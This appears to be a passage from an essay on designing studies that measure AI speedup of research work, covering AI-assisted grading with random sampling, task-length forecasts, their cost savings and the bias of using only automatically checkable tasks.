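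AI graders are more useful for deciding which reports people should review. The researchers can have people review everything the AI flags and a random sample of what it passes, as METR did in reverse with its test failures. The sample lets them estimate how many faults the AI missed. This concentrates the reviewers' time on doubtful work, but reports no longer get equal scrutiny. If AI-assisted reports look more polished, the grader will flag fewer of them, and reviewers will find more of their faults only through the random sample. The researchers should therefore sample each arm separately and draw a larger sample from the arm with fewer flags.

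### Forecasts of task length

Asking how long each task will take without AI is the cheapest of these ways to save money. In the 2025 trial, the forecasts explained about a third of the variation in how long tasks took without AI. If the same holds for the logarithms of those times, a study without forecasts would need about 110 tasks per arm, instead of 72, to tell 2x from 1.5x. Forecasts would therefore save 76 tasks across both arms, or $22,800. METR paid each developer for at most two hours of listing tasks and making forecasts, or no more than $4,800 for 16 developers.

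The σ of 0.62 already includes this saving, so subtracting it again would count it twice. A second forecast from a colleague might explain a little more of the variation. Becker and colleagues also tried to balance the arms by randomizing tasks in blocks, but gave up after 25 because the developers' task lists were too short.

Forecasting how long each task will take has only small drawbacks. The forecaster must know the work well enough to estimate its length, which is harder for exploratory research than for a bug fix. Forecasts also reduce only the noise from differences in task difficulty, not the noise from a reviewer performing worse than usual.

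### Tasks that are cheap to check

Choosing tasks that a computer can check saves the most money. In METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script, for example, an eight-hour session costs $1,200 at $150 an hour, and a computer can measure the script's runtime instead of an expert spending an hour on review. Since everyone does the same task, differences in task difficulty add no noise, and the researchers write the validity rules only once.

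Relying on automatic scores saves the researchers money but narrows the range of tasks the study covers. Automatic scores also let an agent try an idea, measure the result and try again without waiting for a person. AI companies can train their models much more easily on tasks with these scores than on tasks that need human judgment. So the tasks that are cheapest to check may well be the ones where AI helps most.

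If a researcher spends half her time on checkable work, where AI gives a 3x speedup, and half on tasks like choosing experiments and interpreting results, where it gives 1.2x, her whole job speeds up by 1.7x. A study that uses only checkable tasks will measure the 3x speedup precisely and cheaply. Applying that figure to her whole job gives a log bias of 0.56, which is larger than the 0.36 bias the quality controls were meant to remove.

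*Life After Benchmark Saturation* instead used papers without a known correct reproduction, because such papers better reflect real work, but this left its researchers with no way to check the outcomes. A mixed study is probably better than either extreme. Most of its tasks could have automatic checks, and humans could fully review a smaller random sample of ordinary research tasks. The researchers should report the two speedups separately, because an average would depend on how many tasks of each kind the study included.
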